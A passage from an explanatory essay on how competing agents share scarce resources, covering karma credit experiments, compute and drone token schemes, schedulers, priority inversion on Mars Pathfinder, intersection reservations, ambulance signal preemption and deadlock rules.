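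The 2024 paper tested karma on 400 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with 9 credits and never holding more than 18. In each round, each player faced a random, anonymous opponent. The winner scored points equal to their urgency in that round, and the loser scored nothing. Players with higher scores earned more money.

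Half the groups had frequent, moderate urgency (5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise). The rest had rare, high urgency (9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise). Within each pattern, half the groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, and the others could bid only zero or half their balance.

Urgency averages 3 points in both patterns, so a coin toss produces an average of 3 points per encounter. An ideal rule would always let the more urgent person win. With frequent urgency, at least one of the two people is in a hurry in $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ of encounters, so the ideal average is

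$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 4,$$

which is one third more than the coin toss. With rare urgency, the chance is $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$, and the ideal average is

$$0.4375 \times 9 + 0.5625 \times 1 = 4.5,$$

a gain of one half. In theory, karma gets more than 99% of the way to the ideal if everyone bids optimally and values the next round almost as much as the current one.

Real people gained much less. Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, but the median group gained only 5.2% with frequent urgency (about 15% of the possible gain) and 9.1% with rare urgency (about 18%).

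Elokda and colleagues also ranked participants by how much they gained, split them into tenths, and compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated random allocation. Nine of the ten did better with karma, which they report as 90% of participants doing better. Some people in those nine tenths still lost, because luck leaves some people behind under any rule. In the second-lowest tenth, the median person scored 13% less than a coin toss would give on average, compared with 20% less for the same tenth under random allocation. The bottom tenth did worse with karma, mostly because it contained people who had stopped playing and whose bids the system set to zero.

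The main mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. The median bid barely rose with urgency, from 3 credits at low urgency to 4 at high urgency. At low urgency, people bid roughly as if the next round mattered only 60% as much as the current one. Those whose bids were on average within one credit of the optimum got almost the full gain, and those who were two credits off got about half. Much of the bidding was also erratic, so overbidding explains only part of the shortfall.

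Limiting people to two possible bids made no significant difference overall, but training may have made a large one. In the version with frequent urgency and unrestricted bidding, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, close to the theoretical prediction, compared with 13% for the online participants. The experiment didn't test software. An agent that calculates its bids should do at least as well as the students, but somebody still has to tell it how urgent its task is.

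### Whose urgency counts for more

Karma compares a claimant's urgency today with its own urgency on other days. Suppose waiting does a caterer 1 unit of harm on an ordinary trip and 5 on an urgent one, while it does a hospital 100 units of harm on an ordinary trip and 500 on an urgent one. If urgent trips are equally common for both, they have the same reasons to save and spend karma, so they bid alike. When an urgent catering trip meets an ordinary hospital trip, the caterer goes first, and the hospital suffers 100 units of harm to spare the caterer 5.

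The 2025 paper defends this by arguing that a rule that took account of absolute scale would reward users for inflating theirs. In its simulation of 9,000 commuters competing for fast lanes, a rule that compared urgency directly never admitted drivers whose urgency was always moderate, because enough others always had a greater need. If urgency means being late for work, the rule excluded the punctual drivers. Karma instead tends towards the allocation that maximises the product of everyone's gains, so everyone gains something.

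That argument is persuasive for commuters but much less so for a hospital and a caterer. An operator can correct for the difference by giving the hospital a larger share of the payments. If the hospital had a weight of 3 and 17 other users each had a weight of 1, it would receive 3 of every 20 credits. But it could spend them on linen as well as on medicine, so the extra share helps only if the hospital's trips are more important on the whole.

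### Credits for food, flights and computers

Food banks in the United States have used a system like karma for years. They bid "shares" for donated food, and the winners pay what they bid. The organisations that run the system strongly preferred this to a second-price rule because it was simple and transparent. At the end of each day, the system returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks. Elokda and colleagues report that food banks took part actively and donations moved more freely. The conditions suited the scheme unusually well, since the same food banks return every day indefinitely and using money would have seemed wrong.

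Under European law, ordinary drone flights are approved in the order operators file them. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025) proposes waiting until shortly before take-off and then deciding by priority class. Operators choose a high, medium or low class for each flight and spend tokens to enter the upper two. A flight that occupies more airspace for longer requires more tokens. Operators can't trade the tokens, which expire if unused.

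The paper runs 100 simulations of a day with 16 operators and 1,600 flights. Under the present rule, operators who filed early won approval at 1.66 times the rate of those who filed late. Deciding later almost removed this advantage, and the total number of approved flights hardly changed. Which operators benefited then depended on how the authority handed out the tokens.

| How operators get tokens | Who gains an advantage |
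|---|---|
| Unlimited and free | Operators who exaggerate |
| The same number for each | Small operators, which have more tokens per flight |
| By buying them | Operators with higher income per flight |
| In proportion to past traffic | No clear group |

The row for unlimited tokens shows that claims that use up nothing fail just as the lift example suggests. Allocating tokens in proportion to past traffic looks best, but the simulation treated past traffic as fixed, whereas a real operator could file pointless flights this month to get more tokens next month. The simulation also assumed that operators know what each flight is worth and plan accordingly, and it rejected conflicting flights that a real system might reroute. Unlike karma, these tokens come from an authority, so an operator earns nothing by giving way.

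*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) addresses that last problem for organisations that pool computers. In its example, three members each contribute 1 unit of computing per round. Two want 2 units every round, while the third needs nothing for two rounds and then wants 6. A common rule that divides each round's capacity without considering past rounds gives them totals of 4, 4 and 1. The paper's method, LendRecoup, records what each member lends and lets lenders reclaim it first, so the third gets all 3 units in the last round and everyone ends with 3.

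They also prove that no rule that treats members alike can at once repay lenders in this way, avoid wasting capacity and make honesty always the best policy. In one case, a member that needs 1 unit in the first round claims to need nothing and builds up credit. By the fifth round it has received 4.5 useful units instead of 4. Credits can therefore reward members for hiding a need as well as discourage them from inventing one. Under LendRecoup, lying can't help a member in the current round, but it may help later.

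In simulations with demand records from a Google computing cluster, no member did worse under LendRecoup than it would have done alone. Under two rival methods, about 36% of members did, although the worst-off lost only about 4% on average. The model assigns the same value to every useful unit of computing, so LendRecoup gives back amounts of computing without distinguishing urgent jobs from routine ones.

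### Allocation with neither payments nor credits

Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study how a planner can allocate resources without currency. The planner visits agents one by one, asks how much each needs, and immediately decides how much to give. The key assumption is that receiving too much leaves an agent worse off, as when a clinic has to store surplus supplies.

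A cap then makes an honest request each agent's best choice. Each agent gets what it asks for up to a fixed maximum. An agent that needs less than the maximum would only burden itself by asking for more than it needs, and one that needs more than the maximum can't get it by exaggerating. Salamat and colleagues prove that for two agents in sequence, no rule that keeps agents honest beats the best cap if surplus is a small enough burden. When surplus is a large burden, a menu of allowed amounts with a gap in it can do better, because an agent with a small need won't risk asking for the larger amount.

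They simulated 1,440 cases with three agents and scored the planner by how much of each agent's need it met, giving more weight to the worst-served agents. Believing strategic reports lowered the score most when supplies were moderately scarce. The score fell by an average of 36 percentage points when supplies covered 40% of expected need. Rules that encouraged honest reporting recovered part of such losses, typically 8 to 12 points when surplus carried little penalty.

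This approach suits decisions about how much of something an agent may have, such as how many minutes it can reserve a lift, provided that the agent has to wait out any minutes it doesn't need. It doesn't work for deciding who goes first, because a robot with no urgent task loses nothing by going first, so the approach gives it no reason to report its urgency honestly.

### Where credits fail

The most serious failure occurs when an agent has a real emergency but too few credits to win the bid. Suppose the medicine robot has spent all but 3 credits and meets a drinks robot that bids 4. The drinks go first, and the group loses 200 units to save 2. The theoretical loss from karma is under 1% partly because the most urgent need in the model is only nine times the ordinary one. In a hospital it can be a hundred times the ordinary need or more, and emergencies may come in clusters that no sensible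 saver would have planned for.

One owner can also open many accounts. If 20 firms have one account each, each gets 5% of the shared payments. A firm that opens nine more has 10 of 29 accounts and gets about 34%. It can't combine its accounts in one bid, but if it can choose which account makes each claim, it can bid high ten times as often. The remedy is to limit each principal to one account, which requires credentials that name the principal. An operator then has to decide how much more a firm with fifty robots should receive than a firm with one, and any allocation based on fleet size rewards firms for registering idle robots.

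Collusion is harder to stop. Suppose the purple and blue cars agree that whenever they meet, the one in a hurry will bid 1 credit and the other will bid nothing. The car in a hurry still goes first, but it pays 1 credit instead of 6. Both cars keep collecting their shares of everyone else's payments, so their balances grow and they outbid honest cars elsewhere. Bidders can collude in the same way when they pay with money. In the lift auction, the hospital would pay $2 instead of $60 if the laboratory stayed out, and the two could split the $58 saved. Players in the experiment couldn't do this because they didn't know whom they faced. Credentials could reveal who the bidders are, so whoever runs the auction should see their identities but hide them from the other bidders.

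Saving credits makes sense only for an agent that expects to come back. A long but finite series of encounters seems to be enough, since players in the 50-round experiment did about as well in the second half as in the first. But a robot that visits a building once should spend its whole starting balance on its first claim, however trivial. If the building instead gives visitors no credits, an honest visitor with an emergency can't bid at all. To deal with one-time visitors, many buildings could share one credit system, so that a robot that had spent its credits on parking would have none left for the lift.

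### Adding an emergency override

A hospital could let verified emergencies bypass the credit system and use bidding for everything else. If the medicine robot presents an order that the pharmacy signed for this delivery, the robot goes first whatever its credit balance. The drone proposal also keeps medical and police flights outside its token system, but its simulation included none.

The drinks robot should still receive credits when it gives way to an override. Otherwise, firms whose robots often encounter emergencies will keep losing time without compensation. Charging the hospital would drain its account just when many patients are ill. It is better to spread the cost across all accounts, as insurance does. With 20 accounts, taking 0.15 credits from each provides 3 for the robot that yielded and keeps the total number of credits the same.

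The override must remain hard to qualify for. If it takes 2% of the slots, credits still determine who gets nearly every slot, so firms have reason to save them. But if it takes 30%, firms will put their effort into producing evidence of emergencies, much as competing transplant centres once put patients in intensive care to move them up the waiting list.

Some real emergencies will arrive without proof, for example when the pharmacy's computer is down. In such cases, the hospital could let a robot overdraw its account by up to 9 credits, and cancel the debt if an auditor later confirms the emergency. A robot that made a false claim would have to repay the debt by yielding. At 3 credits per encounter, repaying the full 9 would take three encounters. As with penalties, the debt has to belong to the principal.

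## Scheduling by a central manager: computers, networks and road junctions

Auctions and credits give agents a reason to be honest about urgency, but someone still has to collect the claims, rank them and allocate the resource. A *central scheduler* is a program or authority that does this for every claim. Computers and traffic signals have relied on central schedulers for decades, so engineers have had time to learn how they fail. A scheduler's designer has to decide how to order the queue, whether to interrupt work already under way, how to protect the lowest-priority claims, and what happens to interrupted work.

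### Three jobs on one machine

Suppose a hospital computer can run only one job at a time. A backup arrives at minute 0 and needs 10 minutes. A payroll report arrives at minute 1 and needs 6 minutes. A patient's scan arrives from a ward at minute 2 and needs 2 minutes of analysis. The scan has the highest priority and the backup the lowest. A job's wait is the total time it spends not running between its arrival and its completion.

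| Rule | What runs when (minutes) | Backup waits | Report waits | Scan waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Backup 0–10, report 10–16, scan 16–18 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Strict priority | Backup 0–10, scan 10–12, report 12–18 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Strict priority with preemption | Backup 0–1, report 1–2, scan 2–4, report 4–9, backup 9–18 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The machine finishes at minute 18 under all three rules. With priority alone, the scan still waits 8 minutes because the backup happened to start first. If each minute of waiting counts as 1 unit for the backup, 3 for the report and 20 for the scan, the totals under the three rules are 307, 193 and 14 units.

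Preemption does so well here because stopping a job costs nothing, which is rarely true. Suppose the running job has $r$ minutes left, takes $s$ minutes to stop, and then has to redo $l$ minutes of lost work. The urgent job needs $p$ minutes. Write $w_u$ and $w_r$ for the waiting costs per minute of the urgent job and the running one. Preemption spares the urgent job $r - s$ minutes and delays the running job by $s + p + l$, so it pays when

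$$w_u (r - s) > w_r (s + p + l).$$

Suppose a backup that can't save its progress has run for 9 of its 10 minutes. If it can stop at once, interrupting it for the scan saves 20 units and loses 11. Interrupting it for the payroll report would save 3 and lose 15, so the report should wait the remaining minute even though it ranks higher.

When Kubernetes evicts a program, the higher-priority program can't start until the old one exits or its 30 seconds run out. If a program with even higher priority arrives in the meantime, it can take the space, and the program that forced the eviction keeps waiting. A service's owner can also limit how many copies of it may be down at once. The scheduler first looks for programs it can evict without breaking such a limit, but breaks the limit if it finds none.

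Slurm, a job scheduler common on scientific computers, can resume an interrupted job once the urgent one finishes, or return it to the queue to start on other machines, according to Niflheim's *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide for users of a Danish computing cluster. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, says in its manual that a job returns to the queue only if its own settings or the cluster's allow it. Otherwise the scheduler cancels it, and its owner has to notice and submit it again.

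Finer interruptions lose less. *FlowPrefill* (2026) describes a scheduler for language models that can pause a request between individual steps of the computation and later resume it. It reconsiders the order only when a request arrives or finishes, which avoids constant checking. It ranks requests by

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{sgn}(\text{slack})}{\text{deadline}},$$

where slack is the time to spare before the deadline and sgn is +1 or −1 according to its sign. Among requests that can still finish in time, the earliest deadline goes first. A request that is already too late gets a negative number and drops below all of them. That makes sense for a chatbot's reply, which has lost most of its value by then, but it would be a terrible rule for ambulances, because a late ambulance is still urgent.

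### Starvation and its remedies

In the last row of the table, the backup gives way to two jobs and then finishes. If higher-ranked jobs keep arriving and take up a share $\rho$ of the machine's time, a low-priority job that needs $p$ minutes takes on average

$$\frac{p}{1-\rho}$$

minutes from the moment it first starts. A 10-minute backup takes 20 minutes when $\rho$ is 50%, 100 minutes at 90%, and almost 17 hours at 99%. At 100% it may never finish.

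Strictly speaking, starvation is an overload problem. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested four schedulers for language-model requests at about 99% of capacity, with nine short requests for every long one. Under all four, long requests that arrived later did not do steadily worse than earlier ones, as they would have if long requests were starving. But the test was easier on low-priority work than the 99% figure suggests, because the short requests produced only about 13% of the output. Even a scheduler that always favoured them left most of the machine's capacity for the long ones. According to *ProServe* (2025), high-priority traffic can monopolise the hardware under sustained overload.

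A common remedy is ageing, in which a claim's rank rises as it waits. The Vienna Scientific Cluster's *scheduling policy* adds a job's waiting time to points for its size, its service class and how much computing time its owner has already used. Suppose high-priority jobs start 60 points ahead and every waiting job gains 1 point a minute. A low-priority job then loses only to high-priority jobs that arrive less than an hour after it does.

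*Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) balances waiting time against the amount of work left. If a request gains $\alpha$ points for each second it waits and loses $|\beta|$ points for each unit of work remaining, a long request with $L$ units left overtakes a newly arrived short one with $S$ units after waiting

$$\frac{|\beta|}{\alpha}(L - S)$$

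seconds. An operator with impatient users can keep $\alpha$ small and serve short requests quickly, while one with many customers on the same machines can raise it to protect the long ones. The rule applies only to requests whose answers haven't started. Answers in progress keep their capacity.

*Chimera* (2026) uses a blunter rule, in which the scheduler counts how many rounds in a row it has passed over each request. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the request goes ahead of all normal requests, whatever their priority, for a set number of rounds, then returns to its old rank.

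In a hospital, either rule would eventually put a drinks delivery ahead of a patient in cardiac arrest. Ageing should therefore stop just below the emergency tier, but routine claims could then wait indefinitely if emergencies alone fill the lift. Reserving a share of the lift for routine claims prevents this. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, recommends something similar in *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, though mainly to protect urgent work from background work. It recommends running agents in different priority tiers on separate resources, so that no tier can use up another's.

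Reserved resources stand idle when their owners don't need them. If a firm reserves eight of its ten machines for urgent work and two for background work, a ninth urgent job has to wait even when both background machines are free. The firm could instead let urgent work borrow idle machines, but cap it at eight whenever background work is waiting. If background work arrived while its machines were on loan, the firm would have to preempt the urgent jobs on them or make the background work wait for those jobs to finish.

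### The low-priority job that holds the lock

A high rank doesn't help an agent if a lower-ranked one is holding something it needs. Suppose a drinks robot is in the lift, a medicine robot is waiting for it to leave, and the corridor outside is full of linen robots. Linen outranks drinks, so the drinks robot waits in the lift for the linen robots to pass. The medicine robot then has to wait for them too, although it outranks all the others, a problem programmers call *priority inversion*.

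A scheduling fault stopped work on NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft on Mars in 1997. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the fault in a widely circulated email, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). Pathfinder had a single processor, which exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. One high-priority task set up each exchange, another distributed the results, and a low-priority task handled weather data. The failure happened in five steps.

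1. The weather task took a lock on a shared list, which kept other tasks from changing the list at the same time.
2. Medium-priority tasks preempted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock and stopped to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, because they outranked the weather task.
5. The set-up task woke on schedule, found that distribution hadn't finished, and reset the computer.

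A reset didn't lose any data already collected, but it ended the day's planned activities, so the team had to finish them the next day.

The remedy is *priority inheritance*. A task holding a lock that a higher-ranked task needs runs at the higher rank until it releases the lock. Suppose the weather task needs the lock for one more millisecond and the medium-priority tasks have 100 milliseconds of work. The distribution task waits 101 milliseconds without inheritance and only one with it. Jones and Reeves (1997) credit the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

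Pathfinder's operating system already offered priority inheritance, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default for this kind of lock to save processing time, and the team hadn't noticed. Engineers on Earth reproduced the fault in under 18 hours, largely because they had left their tracing tools in the flight software. Switching inheritance on changed every lock of the same kind, so they tested the whole system before sending the fix.

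Reeves, in *Priority Inversion*, explains why testing missed the fault. It appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data while the medium-priority tasks were busy, and the landed mission produced more data than the team's best-case tests had assumed. The team had seen a reset before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and chose to focus on the landing software. A scheduler can pass every test under ordinary load and still fail under heavier load, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

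Priority inheritance requires the scheduler to track which agent holds which resource. In the hospital, it would have to detect that the drinks robot is blocking the medicine, and give that robot the medicine's priority to cross the corridor. The drinks robot should lose that priority once it is clear of the door. Otherwise a caterer could get higher priority for a whole delivery by having its robot stop in doorways.

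### Priority in data centres

Google's cluster manager, Borg, sorts jobs into four priority bands. *Google Borg* (2017), a set of notes on the system, lists them in descending order as monitoring, production, batch and best-effort. A job can take resources from a lower-priority job, even if that means killing the lower-priority job. Borg doesn't let production jobs preempt each other, because each evicted job might then evict another.

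Kubernetes gives each job a numeric priority. An administrator defines named classes with values of up to a billion, and the system reserves two classes with values near two billion for the programs that keep the cluster running. A job without a class normally has a priority of zero.

Services that run language models have begun to do the same for individual requests. NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling* explains that Dynamo, the company's software for distributing requests among copies of a model, accepts two numbers with each request. The strict number sets a tier, and a request in a higher tier always leaves the queue before one in a lower tier. Within a tier, the soft number by default makes Dynamo treat the request as if it had arrived earlier, and a higher number gives a longer head start. An ordinary request can therefore be overtaken only by important requests that arrive within that head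 start, which has the same effect as ageing. The strict tiers have no such limit, so a steady stream of tier-1 requests can hold up tier 0 indefinitely. An operator can also order requests within each tier by Smith's rule.

Both numbers have less effect than their names suggest. Dynamo queues requests only when every suitable copy of the model is busy beyond a set threshold, so at other times there is nothing to reorder. A high rank doesn't reserve capacity or interrupt a request that Dynamo has already sent on. A new request can go straight to a free copy while others are still in the queue. The strict number has no effect inside the engine that runs the model, so a request that leaves Dynamo's queue first can still have to wait its turn in the engine's queue.

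The direction of the priority scale can also cause errors. At least one engine treats lower numbers as higher priority. Dynamo converts its own numbers to the engine's scale, so a developer who reverses them first sends urgent requests to the back of the queue. As in the Avianca case, the sender and receiver interpret the same claim differently.

Any of these schemes fails if everybody marks their work as urgent. Suppose jobs arrive at random, have exponentially distributed durations averaging one minute, and keep a machine busy 90% of the time. Urgent jobs preempt routine ones with no overhead. Standard queueing formulas then give the following average waits.

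| Jobs marked urgent | Urgent jobs wait | Routine jobs wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 49 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 4.3 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 100% | 9 minutes | – |

The average over all jobs is 9 minutes in every row, because the labels affect only who waits. A user who relabels a routine job saves about 10 minutes when few others do it and about 47 minutes when nearly everyone does. The incentive to exaggerate therefore grows as more users do it, and the last honest users wait the longest. *ProServe* describes the same situation at high load, when urgent requests alone exceed what the hardware can process together and those left out are likely to miss their deadlines.

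The usual response is a quota on how much work each user may run at high priority. Google gives out no more production quota than a cluster has capacity for, so every owner can use their full quota at once. Kubernetes administrators can set quotas that keep ordinary users out of the higher priority classes. A user with a tight quota has to choose which jobs to run at high priority, much as a driver in a karma scheme has to choose which trips are worth credits. But unlike karma, a quota gives a user with some to spare no reason to hold back. The limit is also the same whether or not a job is urgent, so a hospital can run out of quota in the middle of a disaster.

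AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends an arbiter that acts only when agents ask it to settle a conflict. Sending every interaction through the arbiter would slow all the agents down. It resolves competing claims to a resource by priority rules, which staff can update without replacing the arbiter, and it passes conflicts it can't resolve to a person.

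### Reserving a path through a junction

A road junction is harder to schedule than a processor because cars can't stop instantly and because several can cross at once if their paths don't meet. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations for driverless cars.

An approaching car sends the junction's manager, a computer, its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can brake and accelerate. The manager divides the junction into a grid of small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If another car has reserved any of those tiles for the same time, allowing a margin for error, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends the car instructions for accelerating through them. A rejected car slows down and sends another request after up to half a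 second. No car may enter without a confirmed reservation, so a lost message can delay a car but can't cause a crash.

The basic rule is first come, first served, but in an early version it caused starvation. A car at the front of a lane would fail to get a reservation and slow down. Cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, then reserved the tiles it needed. The stationary car blocked their way, so they cancelled, and the cycle could repeat many times. The manager now uses each car's proposed speed and arrival time to estimate how far away it is. After rejecting a car, it refuses requests from cars farther back in that lane until the car in front has a reservation.

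In simulations with three lanes in each direction, this added at most about 0.35 seconds to the average car's journey, far less than traffic lights did. But *Incorporating insights from signal optimization into reservation-based intersection controls* reports that first come, first served easily does worse than signals at some junctions, such as asymmetric ones.

Emergency vehicles set a flag in their requests. While one is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to cars in its lane, so the lane empties ahead of it. If the manager rejected all other cars, those ahead of an ambulance would stop and trap it. Granting these reservations is a form of priority inheritance, since the cars in the way get the ambulance's priority for as long as they block it.

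Dresner and Stone simulated 100 hours at each level of traffic, with one vehicle in a thousand being an emergency vehicle. Emergency vehicles had shorter delays than the average vehicle at every level, and their advantage grew as traffic increased. The paper concludes that other drivers lose little. That is plausible at this rate, because with two vehicles a second, an ambulance arrives about every eight minutes. Ambulances could arrive far more often at a junction outside a hospital. The experiment also doesn't show how long ordinary cars would have waited without the emergency rule, because it only compares ambulances with average traffic under that rule.

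The manager can't revoke a reservation, so an ambulance has priority without preemption and must wait for cars that already have a slot. The wait is short because each car crosses quickly. In the simulation, the emergency flag is a yes-or-no value that any car could set. Dresner and Stone leave it to cryptography to protect the flag, and cryptography has the same limits here as in other vehicle credentials.

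When Dresner and Stone tested a junction with 5% of cars under human control, it gave a green light to one lane at a time and let driverless cars through the gaps. Average delays fell sharply, but human drivers waited much longer than the average, and in light traffic longer than they would have at ordinary lights. Tight scheduling also makes a breakdown worse. When one car failed at a junction with six lanes in each direction and the manager did nothing, more than 70 cars crashed. Dresner and Stone report that when the manager rejected new requests and warned the other cars, only one or two were involved.

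### Green lights for ambulances

Cities already use this kind of scheduling in signal preemption, which gives ambulances a green light. Traditionally, an ambulance triggers it on reaching a fixed point, perhaps 1,000 feet before the junction, and the signal returns to normal once the ambulance has passed. If a queue stretches back beyond that point, the ambulance gets stuck before it can trigger the green light that would clear the queue. Even after the ambulance triggers it, the green light is delayed because the signal must keep its full yellow and all-red periods to let cross traffic clear the junction.

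In *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026) simulated the evening rush on a busy road in Gwinnett County, Georgia, and varied when the signals changed.

| When the signal changes for the emergency vehicle | Its average speed |
|---|---|
| No preemption | 31.4 mph |
| At a fixed point before the junction | 34.4 mph |
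| According to live estimates of the queue | 39.3 mph |
| Early enough to come within about 2 seconds of its best time at each junction | 41.6 mph |
| Early enough for its best time | 43.4 mph |

Over five miles, the fixed trigger saves about 50 seconds compared with no preemption, the fourth rule about 140, and the best timing about 158. Roy and colleagues prefer the fourth rule because saving the last second or two at a junction can mean holding the side streets at red for much longer. Strict priority would require the fastest option, whereas the fourth rule gives the side streets a small weight. A trained model that predicted when to change the signals reached 42.5 mph, with side-street delays close to those of the fourth rule.

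Measurements on real streets also show savings, though some of the figures are questionable. San José began to control preemption centrally in 2018. *CEVP Data Story* (Gehami) estimates that each junction added 6 to 8 seconds to a fire engine's journey before the change and about one second after it. An average trip crosses four junctions, so the estimated saving is 20 to 28 seconds. The study also highlights one common route where the average time fell by 107 seconds, from 8 minutes 38 seconds to 6 minutes 51 seconds. That route has six junctions, so the study's estimate per junction accounts for only 30 to 42 seconds of the drop. Either those junctions were unusually slow or something else had changed.

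Saving a few seconds matters less on any one call than the headline suggests, but the benefit adds up over thousands of calls. City of San José, in a fuller version of the study, cites research that linked 4.4 minutes of extra travel to a rise in the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, from 24.9% to 28.2%. If the effect is proportional to the delay, saving 24 seconds would prevent about three deaths per thousand such patients.

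Older evidence needs more care, partly because traffic, signals and vehicles have changed since it was collected. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) still quotes a finding from Denver that preemption cut response times by 14 to 23%. USDOT's *In Denver, Colorado emergency vehicle signal preemption reduced response time* (2001) shows that firefighters timed those journeys themselves in 1977 and 1978. FHWA also cites a 1977 fire department study reporting that emergency-vehicle crashes fell by 71% in St. Paul, Minnesota.

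How much preemption disrupts other traffic depends on how often it happens. FHWA cites research in which preemption lasted 25 seconds on average and side streets usually recovered within one signal cycle. *The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed* (Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues, 2010) used GPS positions from vans that carry disabled and elderly passengers in Las Vegas. Preemption there also lasted 25 seconds on average, but the signals then needed another 198 seconds to get back in step with neighbouring signals. Average speeds on crossing streets fell from 21.9 to 20.1 mph. Vans travelling the same way as the emergency vehicle slowed by a similar amount, and those going the opposite way hardly slowed.

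A loss of under 2 mph for a few minutes is a small sacrifice for a faster ambulance. However, some Las Vegas signals recorded as many as 400 preemptions in a week. If each lasted 223 seconds and none overlapped, such a signal would spend about 25 hours a week, or 15% of the time, out of its normal pattern. Teng and colleagues review one simulation in which a single preemption had little effect and another in which it caused significant delays. In one of the simulations they review, several preemptions in quick succession did more harm because the signals had less time to recover in between.

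Cities can avoid some needless preemptions by connecting traffic signals to the dispatch centre. In the newer systems that FHWA describes, traffic-control software receives data from dispatchers on which vehicles are on high-priority calls, tracks those vehicles, and changes the lights as they approach. An ambulance whose crew is driving to lunch is not on such a call, so the software does not change the lights for it.

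## Yielding when no one is in charge

A dispatch centre can turn the lights green for an ambulance because the city controls every signal. Two robots from different firms that meet at a hospital doorway may have no such authority to decide which goes first. They both stop and wait if each follows the rule "let the other go first", and they block each other in the doorway if each follows the rule "go unless somebody is already in the way".

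Suppose each robot moves forward with probability $q$ at every turn. One gets through only when exactly one of them moves, which has a probability of

$$2q(1-q).$$

When two robots each advance with probability $q$, a turn succeeds if exactly one of them advances, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. This is highest at $q = 0.5$, when half of all turns succeed. The success rate falls to 18% whether the robots advance 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so yielding too often wastes as much time as advancing too often. With $n$ robots, the best choice is $q = 1/n$, at which five robots succeed in 41% of turns.

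If the robots toss coins, one of them gets through the door, but the medicine goes first only half the time. Without exchanging messages, the robots could instead pause for a time that depends on their errand, say one second for medicine, three for linen and five for drinks. But two medicine robots would pause for the same time and still collide, and a caterer could set its drinks robots to pause for only one second.

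Copies of one language model are especially likely to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with identical prompts requested resources without seeing one another's choices. In one test, nine agents that saw a record of an earlier success at resource A completed more jobs than agents without the record, but they crowded onto the same resource and left capacity idle elsewhere. If each had independently chosen A with 81% probability, an average of about 7.3 of the nine jobs would have finished.

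### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard example of this problem is the *dining philosophers*, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits for a neighbour to put one down, and nobody ever eats. This is *deadlock*, a standstill in which every agent waits for another to act or release something. Even two robots can deadlock, if the one in the lift needs the corridor and the one in the corridor needs the lift.

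Deadlock requires that only one agent can use a resource at a time, that agents keep what they hold while they wait for more, that nobody can take it from them, and that the waits form a closed loop. Removing any one of these four conditions prevents deadlock. Preemption removes the third, but it requires somebody with the power to take resources away.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no deterministic program prevents deadlock when the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central memory or process. In their proof, each philosopher takes one small step per round, in turn. If all the philosophers are in the same state before a round, they are all in the same state after it. One philosopher could therefore eat only if all five did, and there aren't enough forks for that.

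The philosophers have to differ in some way, and random choices are enough to make them differ. In Lehmann and Rabin's program, a hungry philosopher picks left or right at random, waits for that fork and lifts it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first fork down and picks again. The chance of a permanent deadlock is zero, even if an adversary decides who acts when. But the program guarantees only that somebody will eat, so an unlucky philosopher can still starve.

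Taking resources in a fixed order prevents deadlock without relying on chance. *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, a note by Dijkstra, numbers the forks and has each philosopher take the lower-numbered one first. If a philosopher is waiting for fork 2 and whoever holds it is also stuck, the holder must be waiting for a higher-numbered fork, and so on. The numbers run out, so somebody can always eat. At a round table, this makes four philosophers start with the fork on one side and the fifth with the fork on the other, so telling one philosopher to pick up the forks in the opposite order has the same effect.

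Dijkstra found the numbering ugly because it is arbitrary. The numbering also requires agents to know in advance what they will need. A robot that holds resource 5 and discovers that it needs resource 2 has to release 5 first. The order doesn't depend on urgency either, so if robots have to reserve the corridor before the lift, a robot carrying medicine has to do so just like one carrying drinks.

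### Who waits and who lets go

Dijkstra's note also describes a rule based on who became hungry first. A philosopher who becomes hungry waits only for neighbours who are already hungry or eating. Since everyone waits for someone who became hungry earlier, the waits can't form a loop. The rule fails if two neighbours become hungry at exactly the same moment, so some mechanism has to prevent that.

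Databases have the same problem when several programs lock records. They often use one of two age-based rules, which also determine which program has to release its lock.

| Rule | An older program wants what a younger one holds | A younger program wants what an older one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older one waits | The younger one releases everything and starts again |
| Wound-wait | The younger one releases everything and starts again | The younger one waits |

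Under wait-die, only older programs wait for younger ones, and under wound-wait, only younger ones wait for older ones, so neither rule lets programs wait for each other in a loop. A program that restarts keeps its original age, so it eventually becomes the oldest and gets what it needs.

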